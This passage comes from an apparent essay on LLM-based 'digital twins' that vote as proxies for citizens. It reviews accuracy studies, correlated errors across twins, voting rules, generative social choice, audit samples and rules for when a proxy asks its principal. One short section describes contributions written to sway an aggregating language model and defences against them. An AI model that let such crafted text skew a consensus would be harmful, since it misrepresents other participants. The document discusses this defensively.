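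The twins' predictions were badly wrong on some questions. Toubia and colleagues asked about a flu that kills 10 per cent of those it affects and a vaccine that carries a 5 per cent risk of death. About 45 per cent of the participants refused the vaccine, but only 4 per cent of the twins did. About 45 per cent of participants also supported more deportations, while 74 per cent of the twins opposed them. A good average across 17 tasks doesn't rule out errors this large on a question that might appear in a real referendum.

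### The Columbia mega-study

Toubia and Gui then joined a larger team, mostly at Columbia University, to test the same twins on new material. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the team invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 studies on subjects including news sharing, luxury goods, privacy, political donations and hiring by algorithm. They preregistered 164 outcomes. 1,784 people took part, each in seven or eight studies on average.

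Each twin was GPT-4.1 given one person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text. The twin then filled in the same new questionnaire as that person. For comparison, the researchers also tested the model with only 14 demographic facts about the person, and with no personal information.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
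|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference of 0.002 between the full persona and demographics could easily be due to chance. The full persona beat the model with no personal information by only 0.014, less than a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 7. Nearly all of the twins' advantage over random answers came from the base model's predictions of how people in general respond.

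Personal data helped more with correlation, but a correlation of 0.2 is still weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. The twins' answers account for about 4 per cent (0.2 squared) of the differences between people.

Peng and colleagues use an example to explain how correlation improved when accuracy didn't. Two people of similar background rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins given full personas might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the full-persona twins rank the two people correctly. That might be enough for a campaign looking for its keenest supporters, but Irene's proxy has to get her own answer right.

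The first of the five distortions the researchers describe is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins vary too little. The twins' answers were less spread out than the participants' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers the model gave with no personal information (an average distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to the participants' answers (0.252). This second comparison seems a little harsh, because people's answers contain random variation that nobody could predict, so even an excellent twin might be closer to another prediction that lacks this variation than to the person. But twins built from interviews and surveys passed a similar test in the study by Park and colleagues, so it isn't impossible to pass.

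Stereotyping is a related problem. The full-persona twins were even closer to the twins given only demographics, at a distance of 0.132. So although the extra information should have distinguished Irene from other bus drivers her age, the model mostly kept answering as a typical one. The twins also show representation bias, meaning that they are more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views.

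The twins' answers also showed ideological biases, though not consistently to the left or right. Compared with the people they represented, the twins more often described others as fair and trustworthy, and expressed more willingness to pay taxes for other people's healthcare. Their answers were also more favorable to technology, accepting hiring by algorithm more readily and rating targeted advertising as less intrusive. These errors are especially troublesome when votes are added up, because they push many twins in the same direction.

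Finally, the twins were hyper-rational, meaning too well informed and too logical. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly where people didn't. They also failed to show the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a new scenario. They showed it strongly in a famous experiment, probably because the model had learned about that experiment in training. Tests based on well-known studies can therefore make twins look more human than they are.

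The twins' errors could come from the language model or from the information about each person. Peng and colleagues investigated this with XGBoost, a conventional statistical method that learns from other participants' answers to the same question it has to predict. Even with 650 people's answers and the same full personas, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Hundreds of answers about personality, reasoning and economic choices apparently contain little information about, for example, whether someone would share a particular article. The twins matched the correlation that XGBoost achieved after training on about 180 people, without needing anyone to run the survey first. That would be useful to a researcher planning a study, though this level of accuracy is far from enough for a proxy.

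### Why the studies disagree

The twins' raw accuracy was similar in Twin-2K-500 (0.72) and the mega-study (0.75), though the questions differed. The later result looks worse mainly because Peng and colleagues also reported how well the model did when given only demographics or no information about the person. Toubia and colleagues had compared the Twin-2K-500 twins only with random answers and with the participants' own consistency.

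A reanalysis suggests that the original dataset had the same weakness. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that Florès found an accuracy of 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with up to 500 of each person's own answers. The sample was too small to rule out an improvement in correlation.

The studies also calculated correlation differently. Park and colleagues reported a much higher figure in 2024, but Peng and colleagues point out that the 2024 study calculated it across questions for each participant, rather than across participants for each question. As the invented ratings of the night bus and the closure show, a correlation across questions can be high even when twins predict only what is generally popular.

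These differences in measurement don't fully explain why Park and colleagues found a large gain over demographics and Peng and colleagues found almost none. A better explanation is probably how closely the information about a person relates to the questions. Park and colleagues predicted one General Social Survey answer from other answers to the same survey, or from an interview that covered many of the same subjects. Peng and colleagues used personality scales and reasoning tests to predict reactions to unfamiliar situations. When Park and colleagues moved from attitudes to economic games, richer information didn't improve their twins' predictions either. Their use of interviews doesn't obviously explain the gap, since surveys alone did just as well as interviews alone in their study.

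Peng and colleagues suspected that some of the questions in the earlier study might overlap with the interviews. Park and colleagues checked 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions for near-duplicates, first with a language model and then by hand, and removed 27 survey questions. The remaining questions may still be similar to the interview questions, but this wouldn't necessarily be a flaw in a proxy, since a city that wants twins to vote on transport could reasonably ask people about transport.

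In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested more directly how much relevant information matters by varying what the twins received before answering a personality questionnaire. Twins given items closely related to the traits in question did almost as well as twins given all the available information, and sometimes better, while twins given only demographics did poorly. Three questions about cars, disability and council spending would probably help Irene's twin predict her view of the closure more than a hundred about her personality.

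### Whether newer models help

Peng and colleagues repeated their tests with several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None did better overall than GPT-4.1, whose correlation rose to 0.232 when the researchers removed the randomness from its answers. A version fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500 didn't beat it either.

Zhang and Ma ran the Twin-2K-500 tests on six models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 per cent, and the best model only equalled GPT-4.1-mini from the year before. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers might produce. Correlations across questions were again much higher.

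DeepSeek V4-Flash improved on a different measure, reproducing 11 of the 16 effects that the researchers looked for in the classic experiments, while the other five models reproduced between five and seven. These effects are differences between average answers, so a model can reproduce them without correctly predicting how each person behaves. On the vaccine question, the models for which Zhang and Ma give figures refused the vaccine in 0.2 to 9.4 per cent of cases, still far below the 45 per cent among humans.

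Park and colleagues obtained the strongest result with a current frontier model, using Claude Opus 5.5. Given only interviews, it predicted participants' answers 87 per cent as accurately as participants reproduced their own, compared with the 85 per cent reported in 2024 with an older model. This comparison is rough because the researchers also revised their analysis. But adding survey answers to the interviews raised raw accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, probably more than two years of progress in models did. I expect better questions to improve proxies more than the next model will.

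Some proposals rely on information people have already left online. Hidalgo, for example, would let a voter's software representative learn from social media. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, tested that kind of data by giving models a person's Facebook posts and asking them to complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. They compared these answers with the ones the same models gave without any posts, and with values typical of the general population.

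Neither including the posts nor adding more of them consistently improved the predictions. The models did best for people near the middle of each trait. For people with very high or very low scores, the predictions often stayed near the middle, or were good at one end of the scale and bad at the other. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a person's actual trait scores, it turned them into fairly consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism, so its main difficulty seems to have been inferring personality from the posts.

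The models in that test (GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) are old now, and a current model may infer more from the same posts. The test was also about personality rather than political views, and someone who posts about car bans every week would presumably be easy to predict on that subject. But many voters don't post about politics at all, and their twins would have to rely on indirect evidence from posts about other subjects.

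### A test on Brazilian policies

Most of these studies concern attitudes, personality or shopping. In the Brazilian experiment, which Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo first published in 2024, fine-tuned models had to predict which of two policies each participant in the test half had picked, a task much closer to predicting a vote.

Gudiño-Rosero reports that the best model, LLaMA-2 7B, predicted 76.7 per cent of the choices correctly. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B got between 69 and 70 per cent right. BERT, an older and much simpler language model, did no better than random guessing, which would get 50 per cent.

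The researchers also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. The comparison matters because augmented democracy is meant to let people depart from their party. The models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For choices by left-wing participants in favour of Lula's proposals, the rule was right 71 per cent of the time and every model at least 80 per cent. The models were also right 65 to 77 per cent of the time on choices between two proposals from the same programme, which the rule can't predict.

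For people in the test half, the models were given only the demographic line and none of the person's own choices, so their success does not show that they had learned how individual Brazilians differ from their parties. Some of that success may come from learning, during fine-tuning, which proposals were popular with everyone. The bundle rule has no information about popularity, which makes it easier to beat.

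The experiment therefore tests how well demographics and general popularity predict political choices, and hardly tests digital twins in the sense used here. A proper test would give the model 25 of a person's 33 or so choices and have it predict the rest. Some people would also answer the same questions twice, because without knowing how consistently each person answers, we can't tell whether 77 per cent is close to the best possible result. The models tested are also now outdated.

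The experiment was more successful at predicting the group's preferences. Gudiño-Rosero calculated a win rate for each proposal, the share of its comparisons that it won. Win rates based on the choices of 5 per cent of participants, or about 13 people, accounted for only about 30 per cent of the variation in the full group's win rates. He then used a model trained on those people to predict the choices of another fifth of the participants. Adding these predictions raised the figure to about 75 per cent. When he started with a quarter of the participants, the gain was 7 to 10 percentage points.

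The lack of personal information matters much less for estimating a proposal's win rate. If the model wrongly predicts that one woman prefers a proposal and wrongly predicts that another doesn't, the errors cancel out. But the 267 people who volunteered on a website aren't a representative sample of Brazilians, and the researchers don't claim to have estimated the country's opinion.

Current models can also be quite accurate about groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) includes results for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on new survey questions. On average, 3 to 4 per cent of the predicted answers would need to change for the predicted distribution to match the real one.

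However, success on familiar questions may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found that the THESEUS system came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but was off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their employer, Verasight, is a survey firm with a commercial interest in the answer. The pattern is still plausible because pollsters ask about presidential approval constantly, and the published results can end up in a model's training data. Proposals in a local referendum are much more like the newer or less prominent questions.

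### Whose twins are least accurate

Average accuracy also hides differences between groups of people. In the Brazilian experiment, all six main models predicted liberals' choices better than those of conservatives and centrists, and graduates' choices better than those of people without a degree. Gudiño-Rosero had trained these models on equal numbers from each group, so the larger number of liberals in the sample doesn't explain the political gap. Accuracy did not differ consistently between men and women.

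Pew Research Center describes a similar pattern in research on AI-generated survey results, which tend to stereotype groups, understate disagreement and represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones. The mega-study's result differs slightly, in that its twins were most accurate for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance, and less accurate for people at either end.

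Richer information about the person seems to make accuracy more even across groups. In Park and colleagues' study, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted political groups was 7.9 percentage points for twins with demographics and 5.2 points for those with interviews and surveys. The gap by education fell from 6.9 points to 2.7. The twins with interviews and surveys also had almost no overall lean to the left or right. This contrasts with the deportation question in Twin-2K-500, although a small average lean could still hide large errors on particular questions.

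Some of the remaining differences in accuracy between groups come from how consistently people answer. Participants' own consistency differed by 5.2 points between political groups, the same gap as in the accuracy of the richer twins. If a group changes its answers more often, even a perfect model of its members would match them less often. Normalised accuracy can separate people who are hard to predict from people the model represents poorly.

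More information didn't reduce every gap. For religious attendance, the difference between groups grew from 2.7 percentage points with demographics to 3.9 with interviews and surveys. Comparing groups can also miss errors about individuals. A religious bus driver with unusual views on traffic may belong to several groups that the twins predict well on average and still have a twin that votes differently than she would.

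## What happens when proxies' votes are added up

When Irene's twin votes against her wishes, it fails her whatever the result, but its mistake affects the result only if other twins' mistakes don't cancel it out. One set of twins can therefore produce the correct result in its referendum while another, with nearly the same average accuracy, produces a badly wrong result in a different one.

### When errors cancel and when they decide

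Suppose 6,000 of a town's 10,000 voters favour the night bus, and each twin has a 75 per cent chance of voting as its principal would. Supporters' twins cast about 4,500 votes for the bus, and opponents' twins add about 1,000 by mistake. The bus gets 55 per cent instead of 60 and still wins. If every twin has the same accuracy *a*, and *p* is the true level of support, then on average:

Support among twins − 50% = (2*a* − 1) × (*p* − 50%)

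If twins are wrong equally often about voters on both sides, and right more than half the time, their errors shrink a majority but don't reverse it. An accuracy of 0.75, for example, halves the majority's distance from 50 per cent.

Chance errors by the twins can still change the result when few people vote or the margin is small. If only 100 people vote and 60 of them favour the bus, their twins will reject it about one time in ten. If 5,100 of the 10,000 favour it, the risk is about 12 per cent.

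Now suppose the town must choose between two traffic plans, A and B, and 55 per cent of voters prefer B. The twins of B's supporters are right 60 per cent of the time, and those of A's supporters 90 per cent.

| Voters | Share of all voters | Twins vote for B | Twins vote for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer B | 55% | 33% | 22% |
| Prefer A | 45% | 4.5% | 40.5% |
| Total | 100% | 37.5% | 62.5% |

B loses heavily, although the twins' average accuracy is 73.5 per cent (33 + 40.5), hardly lower than in the first example. This happens because the twins mistakenly switch 22 per cent of all votes from B to A and only 4.5 per cent from A to B. At these error rates, B would need the support of more than 80 per cent of voters to win.

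A single accuracy figure therefore can't show whether twins' votes would produce the same referendum result as people's votes. We would also need to know how accurate the twins are for voters on each side of that specific question, since twins that lean towards A on traffic may lean the other way on swimming pools.

### One base model, many similar mistakes

One-sided error can arise without a biased designer. Suppose half of the voters have given their twins information that settles the choice between A and B, and those twins vote correctly. For the other half, the base model guesses A 80 per cent of the time, whichever option the voter prefers. The twins of A's supporters are then right 90 per cent of the time (50 + 40) and those of B's supporters 60 per cent (50 + 10), as in the table. Half is a realistic share. For about half of the scored questions, the interviews that Park and colleagues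 used contained neither an answer nor a basis for inferring one.

Adding voters makes the wrong result more certain, because the guesses come from one model and lean the same way in every twin. With 100 voters, B would win a majority of the twins' votes by luck in about one in a thousand referendums, and with 10,000 voters this would practically never happen.

The hope that large numbers will correct individual errors goes back to the philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet. *Aggregating Information by Voting* describes his argument of 1785 as a statistical one about a large number of people who each judge two alternatives independently. If each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is almost certainly right. Twins on one base model aren't independent, and even a weak connection between their errors matters. If the errors of any two twins have a correlation of *ρ*,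 the average of *n* twins is only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

With 10,000 twins and a correlation of just 0.05, that comes to about 20.

An early experiment shows what shared errors look like. *LLM Voting*, by Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024), studied participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a city's budget. In the experiment, 180 students had 60,000 Swiss francs to allocate among 24 projects in Zurich. The same list of projects went to 180 simulated voters on GPT-4 Turbo and 180 on LLaMA-2. When the only personal information provided was that the voter was a university student, GPT-4's votes leaned heavily towards transport, especially cycling, unlike the students' votes.

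Some of the shared errors came from the order and numbering of the projects, not from anyone's politics. When the researchers reversed the order of the list, LLaMA-2's collective ranking was slightly negatively correlated with its earlier one. Reversing the projects' identification numbers raised some of GPT-4's least popular projects. Each simulated voter still gave convincing reasons for its choices, so the shift was visible only in the totals, and a student who read only her own twin's explanation would have had no reason to suspect it.

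Adding a persona based on each student's stated interests reduced GPT-4's lean towards transport. The match between its collective ranking and the students' rose from 0.39 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. But the personas also created a new shared error. The simulated voters favoured their own districts and preferred kinds of project more strongly than the students had, perhaps because the students also cared about other people's needs. Both models are now outdated, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. But thousands of proxies running on one model can still share the same errors. Spreading voters across several companies' models would help only to the extent that those models make different errors.

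### Virtual democracy

Researchers were adding up predicted votes before language models could stand in for voters. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes this approach, called virtual democracy, in three steps. First, people make choices in example dilemmas. Software then learns a model of each person's preferences. When a new dilemma arises, the software predicts how everyone would rank the options and combines the rankings with a voting rule.

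Noothigattu and colleagues proposed this in 2018 and applied it to what a self-driving car should do in an emergency, using choices from 1.3 million people. A car can't consult 1.3 million models in a split second, so they combined the models beforehand into a single model of society's preferences. They designed it so that almost all reasonable voting rules would pick the same option. Kahng and colleagues point out that combining the models loses accuracy, possibly a significant amount. It also means that no individual votes are cast at the moment of decision, so a person can't compare her proxy's vote with her own view.

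A smaller project, *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), kept the individual models. It worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers carry donated food to organisations such as food pantries. Someone has to decide which organisation gets each donation. Choosing the nearest one shortens the volunteer's drive, but always doing so would leave other organisations with little.

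Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff each made roughly 100 choices between pairs of possible recipients, described by seven features, such as distance and the time since the last donation. The resulting models predicted about 90 per cent of these choices correctly. For each new donation, the models rank hundreds of organisations, and the software combines the rankings, giving each group a weight that the participants chose. Staff see the recommendation and the reasons for it. In a test on past donations, the system spread food more equally than human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency.

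Participants said they felt confident that their models represented them. The accuracy figure is better evidence, but it comes from an unusually easy case. All 100 choices were about the same kind of decision the model would later make, with the same seven features. A town that votes on a bus one month and a swimming pool the next can't train its twins that way.

### Which voting rules withstand errors

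The food project uses the Borda count. With three options, each voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second 1 and the third none, and the option with the most points wins. Many other rules, including Kemeny's, Copeland's and Schulze's methods, compare options in pairs and follow the majority in each pair, as long as the majorities don't contradict one another.

Kahng and colleagues asked which voting rules would give the same ranking from predicted votes as from real ones. They assumed that prediction errors follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of options in the wrong order makes a predicted ranking less likely by a constant factor, *φ*. Under this model, a prediction is much more likely to swap someone's first and second choices than their first and last.

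Suppose 55 per cent of voters rank the night bus first, the swimming pool second and the closure of the old town third. The other 45 per cent rank the pool first, the closure second and the bus third. With *φ* at 0.25, a twin swaps each pair of neighbouring options in its voter's ranking 20 per cent of the time, and swaps the order of the first and third options about 9 per cent of the time.

| | Prefer bus to pool | Bus, average points | Pool, average points | Closure, average points |
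|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real votes | 55% | 1.10 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Twins' votes | 47.9% | 1.07 | 1.32 | 0.61 |

A rule that follows pairwise majorities puts the bus first with real votes but the pool first with twins' votes. The twins' errors aren't biased towards either project, but they hurt the bus more because its supporters rank the pool right behind it, while its opponents rank the two far apart. The Borda ranking is the same with both sets of votes.

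Kahng and colleagues prove that this can happen under every rule in the pairwise family. For each rule, there are electorates with large majorities in which predicted votes will almost certainly produce a different ranking than their true votes would, once enough people vote. Under Borda, if two options' true average scores are far enough apart, the chance of reversing them shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, Borda reversed no pairs when *φ* was 0.3 or lower. With noisier predictions it made mistakes, but they quickly became rarer as the true gap between two options widened.

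Borda is stable in the example because it never followed the majority. Even with perfect information, it ranks the pool above the bus, although 55 per cent of voters prefer the bus. If the closure weren't on the list, the bus would win under Borda too, so whoever draws up the list can influence the winner. Twins' ability to reproduce Borda's result matters only if the city wants the result that Borda gives with real votes.

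The proof also assumes that each twin's errors scatter around its own principal's ranking. The errors must be independent between twins too, because the proof multiplies the voters' chances of error together. Twins that share a base model violate both assumptions. If a bias towards transport moved the bus from third place to second for every twin whose principal opposes the bus, the bus would average 1.55 points and overtake the pool at 1.45, and adding more voters would not reverse the result.

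Borda has some support on other grounds. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) compares rules by how far their winners are from options that no group is large enough to veto, when each group's veto power is proportional to its size. A rule designed for this purpose did best, followed by Borda, and plurality, which counts only first choices, did worst. The order was the same for synthetic opinions about written statements and for real preference data. This supports Borda as fair to groups, but doesn't make it any safer against a shared lean.

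Proportional rules may be better protected. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 elections, using data from US national elections and participatory budgeting in the Swiss town of Aarau. They tested six language models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1. In the two-way US elections, the models' individual choices matched people's 84.5 per cent of the time. On the real Aarau ballots, which had many projects, the match was below 6 per cent, measured by comparing projects in pairs.

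The collective results matched far better. The similarity between the outcomes from simulated and human votes averaged 69.9 per cent under two proportional rules, the method of equal shares and Phragmén's rule. That was 31.6 per cent higher than under the usual method, which funds the most popular projects one after another until the money runs out. Equal shares tends to fund more projects, which could inflate the similarity, but an advantage of 22.8 per cent remained when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

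The method of equal shares divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters' shares can pay for it. With 60,000 francs and 100 voters, each voter has 600 francs, so a project that costs 6,000 francs needs at least ten supporters. This probably limits the harm from a bias that all the twins share. If every twin liked cycling too much, they could still spend each franc only once, and supporters of a library could put whatever they had left after the cycle lanes toward it.

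Majumdar and colleagues also found that simulated votes helped most when they replaced those of people likely to abstain, such as residents with little trust in institutions. This is the best evidence so far that collective results can be close to the real ones even when individual votes are predicted poorly. Some of the similarity may come from the projects' costs, which are the same whoever votes, and a comparison with random ballots would help show how much. The finding also doesn't carry over to a referendum on plans A and B, which has one winner and no budget to share.

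### Statements that nobody has voted on

All these rules need a list of options, but in a discussion about abortion or traffic, the best option may be a compromise that nobody has written yet. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model both to write new statements and to predict how much each participant would agree with them.

The researchers surveyed 100 US residents about abortion. Participants explained their views in their own words and rated five example statements from 0 to 6 for how well each captured their opinion. To test the predictions, the researchers hid one rating and gave GPT-4o everything else the participant had written, including the other four ratings and the reasons for them. As the prediction, they used the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each.

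The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two real ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time. The figure was still 83.3 per cent when two people had rated the same statement, so the model was predicting differences between people, not only which statements were popular. These results are encouraging compared with the weak correlations in the Columbia study, probably because participants had just written at length about the subject of the statements.

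The aim was a list of five statements that represented the 100 participants proportionally, with each statement standing for 20 of them. Fish and colleagues call their standard balanced justified representation. Suppose at least 20 people would all rate the same statement 5 or higher, whether or not anyone has written it. Then at least one of them must be matched with a statement that he or she rates 5 or higher. The same must hold for every other rating level. One satisfied member is not much for a group of 20, but the rule applies to every group of that size at once.

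To meet this standard, the model writes the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the participants is as high as possible. The software assigns it to the 20 people who like it most, removes them, and repeats the process with the rest. This works because every group of 20 is still complete at the start of the round in which it first loses a member, so the model could write that group's favourite statement. The statement it chooses has a 20th-highest rating at least as high as that one's, so the departing member rates it at least as highly as the standard demands.

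That argument requires the model to predict every rating correctly and to find the best of all possible statements. GPT-4o struggled with the second task because it was bad at identifying people who might agree, so the researchers had to group participants by a separate method and ask GPT-4o only to write a statement for each group. When there are too many participants for one prompt, the software can use random samples of them, but the guarantee then also requires that opinions follow some pattern, such as varying along a few dimensions.

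A follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), works out how the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. If predicted ratings can be wrong by up to *β* points, and the model's statements can fall short of the intended rating by up to *δ* points, the guarantee weakens by 2*β* + *δ*. If a statement wins only a fraction *γ* of the support the best one would have won, a group must also be 1/*γ* times as large for the guarantee to cover it.

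If *β* and *δ* are both 1 and *γ* is 0.8, a group needs 25 members instead of 20. People in a group that large could still end up with statements they rate 3, even if they would all give some other statement a 6, and the guarantee would hold. Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no other procedure can improve on the loss of 2*β* + *δ* in the worst case. The real guarantee would be weaker than in this example, because *β* is the largest error, whereas the 0.93 that Fish and colleagues measured is an average. Their simulations did much better than the worst case.

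The strongest evidence comes from asking people. Fish and colleagues showed their five statements to 100 new participants and matched each statement with 20 of them. 84 participants said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Boehmer and colleagues couldn't ask the people in their datasets, which included drug reviews and suggestions for the city of Bowling Green, so they used GPT-4o to produce the lists and a different GPT-4o prompt to rate them. Their lists beat four alternatives, but the ratings from the two prompts correlated only weakly. Both prompts were supposed to predict the same people's opinions, so at least one must often have been wrong.

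### Asking a few hundred people

The same remedy works for plans A and B. An audit sample is a random set of principals who answer the question themselves. In such a sample of 400 of the town's voters, about 220, or 55 per cent, will choose B. The standard error, the typical size of a random sample's error, is 2.5 percentage points, so a majority of the sample will choose B about 39 times out of 40. A majority of all 10,000 twins would choose A practically every time.

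The twins can still make the sample more precise, because their votes reveal something about who happened to be in it. Suppose 57 per cent of the 400 choose B. Their own twins vote 40 per cent for B, compared with 37.5 per cent among all twins. The sample has probably drawn a few too many supporters of B, so 57 per cent is a little too high. The corrected estimate is:

Share of the sample for B − *λ* × (share of the sample's twins for B − share of all twins for B)

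*λ* sets how much weight the twins get. At zero, the estimate ignores them. The best value depends on how closely the twins' votes track people's. Here it is about 0.53, which gives an estimate of 57 − 0.53 × 2.5, or 55.7 per cent. The twins' lean towards A does not bias the estimate, because it affects both figures in the brackets equally and subtracting one from the other removes it.

How much this helps depends on *r*, the correlation between people's votes and their twins' votes. With the best *λ* and a very large set of twins, each answer is worth 1 / (1 − *r*²) answers without twins. In the example, 33 per cent of voters prefer B and have a twin that votes for it, so:

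*r* = (0.33 − 0.55 × 0.375) / √(0.55 × 0.45 × 0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.51

The 400 answers are then as informative as about 543. At the Columbia study's correlation of 0.20, they would be as informative as about 417. The correlation would have to be 0.71 for them to be as informative as 800.

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. The predictions can make the estimate more precise, and the human sample keeps even bad predictions from making it systematically too high or too low. But giving the predictions too much weight can make the estimate less precise. Setting *λ* to 1 amounts to taking the twins' total and adding the average error found in the sample. The 400 answers in the example would then give only as much precision as about 422 answers without twins. With the same *λ*, a correlation of 0.20, and twins whose votes vary as much as people's, they would give only as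 much as 250, so the town would do better to ignore the twins.

The twins must also be built without the audit answers. If a twin has already received Irene's answer to the audit question, it will match her, and the audit will underestimate the errors among the thousands of people who weren't asked.

The gains in the Brazilian experiment were much larger, but Gudiño-Rosero began with as few as 13 people and 67 proposals, so the sample alone contained hardly any information about most of the proposals. Adding predicted choices in this way fills gaps in the sample, but it doesn't protect against a bias that all the predictions share, which the correction is meant to address.

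An audit takes work because the twins' lean can change from one question to the next, so every question needs its own sample. For 87 votes a week, the number of bills in Hidalgo's example, sampling 400 people per vote means 34,800 answers, or about three and a half per resident in a town of 10,000. That is far fewer than 87 each, but it isn't the effortless democracy that some proposals promise. The 400 people must also reply. If busy people like Irene tend to prefer B and ignore the request, the audit will underestimate support for B too.

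An audit also doesn't correct individual votes. It can show that the twins of B's supporters are often wrong without showing which ones. If the twins' votes are meant to be binding, the town needs a rule, set in advance, for what happens when the audit contradicts them. It could hold an ordinary vote whenever the audit points to a different winner or is too close to call.

### Text written to sway the result

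Random audits detect honest errors, but some participants may try to influence the system that combines everyone's views. An ordinary ballot gives them little opportunity, because it counts once whatever they write on it. A language model that reads everybody's opinions and drafts a consensus is less predictable. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, observe that such a model does for text what a voting rule does for numerical preferences. But anyone can recalculate the result of a voting rule, while the model's output can depend on how a contribution is worded as well as on the opinion in it.

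Text written to sway the aggregating model can therefore shift a consensus by giving one view too much weight or suppressing another. Using opinions from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the United Kingdom, Gudiño-Rosero examined how this effect varied with the balance of opinion and the style of the text. He also tested a defence that screens contributions for manipulation, converts opinions into a structured form, and trains the model to resist any manipulation that remains.

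A town can limit the damage from a manipulative text by having software turn each contribution into a rating or ranking separately, then counting the results with a fixed rule. The text may still distort its own author's vote, but it cannot directly change anyone else's. If a model has to draft the consensus from all the texts together, organisers can run it again with one contribution left out at a time. If removing one opinion out of a hundred changes the outcome, somebody should read that opinion before the town adopts the result.

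## How a proxy is kept in line with its principal

An audit sample checks a town's proxies as a group, but only Irene can say whether her own proxy is right. The proxy can ask her questions before a subject comes up, ask when its prediction is uncertain, or let her correct its actions afterwards. All three are forms of calibration, which means keeping a proxy's outputs in line with its principal. Calibration uses up the attention that a proxy should save, so the difficulty is to get enough accuracy out of very few questions.

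### Asking beforehand

Fulay and colleagues propose asking investors for their views when they join and regularly after that, for example before a particular shareholder meeting. A fund that expects several proposals on climate policy would ask about climate policy first. This fits the evidence that twins predict best when the information about a person is closely related to the question.

People can also help write the persona. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in the UK to shape agents that would represent them on household energy decisions, such as when to charge an electric car. GPT-5 first turned each person's answers to a background survey into a description of their values, personality, attitudes and home. In an interview of about an hour, the person corrected the description, tried out the agent and refined it. The person and the agent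 then separately answered questions about the same five scenarios.

Most participants came to feel that their agents represented them well, and some thought the agents expressed their preferences better than they could themselves. But when people and agents answered separately, their answers matched in only some cases, and the agents' answers were more alike, more decisive and more abstract than the people's. Fell calls this kind of participation an "overtrust engine" because it builds confidence in the agent while hiding its errors. The study had twelve participants, too few to show how common the effect is.

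The effect is still plausible, because correcting a description is a different task from checking decisions. Irene can confirm that her file records the Thursday drives correctly without learning how the model will apply them to a proposal on parking fees. A better test would ask her to vote on a few sample proposals before showing her the proxy's votes. If she reads the proxy's fluent reasoning first, she may agree with it, especially on a subject she has never thought about. Most people have never thought about household energy, as Fell points out, so an agent may help form the preference it is supposed to represent.

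### When to interrupt

No interview covers everything, so a proxy needs a consultation rule to decide whether to act alone or ask. Suppose a wrong decision costs Irene 10 units and an interruption costs her 1. If the proxy acts alone, it costs her 10 times its chance of being wrong, on average. If it asks and she answers correctly, it costs her 1. The proxy should therefore ask whenever

(1 − confidence) × cost of an error > cost of an interruption

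A proxy should ask its principal when the expected cost of an error is greater than the cost of asking. If asking costs 1 and an error costs 10, it should ask whenever its confidence is below 90 per cent. If the error would cost 50, as with a bad electricity contract, the threshold rises to 98 per cent. If it would cost only 2, the threshold falls to 50 per cent, and a proxy choosing between two options never needs to ask, because it is always at least 50 per cent confident in one of them. A spending cap lowers the cost of an error, so it reduces both the possible loss and the number of questions.

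The effect of an interruption on a task also depends on when it comes, according to research cited in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026). A question disrupts Irene more while she is driving the night bus than during her break. Her answer may also be wrong. If she replies in a hurry and would take back one reply in ten, asking still leaves a 10 per cent chance of error. With interruptions and errors weighted as before, the proxy should then ask when its confidence is below 80 per cent instead of 90.

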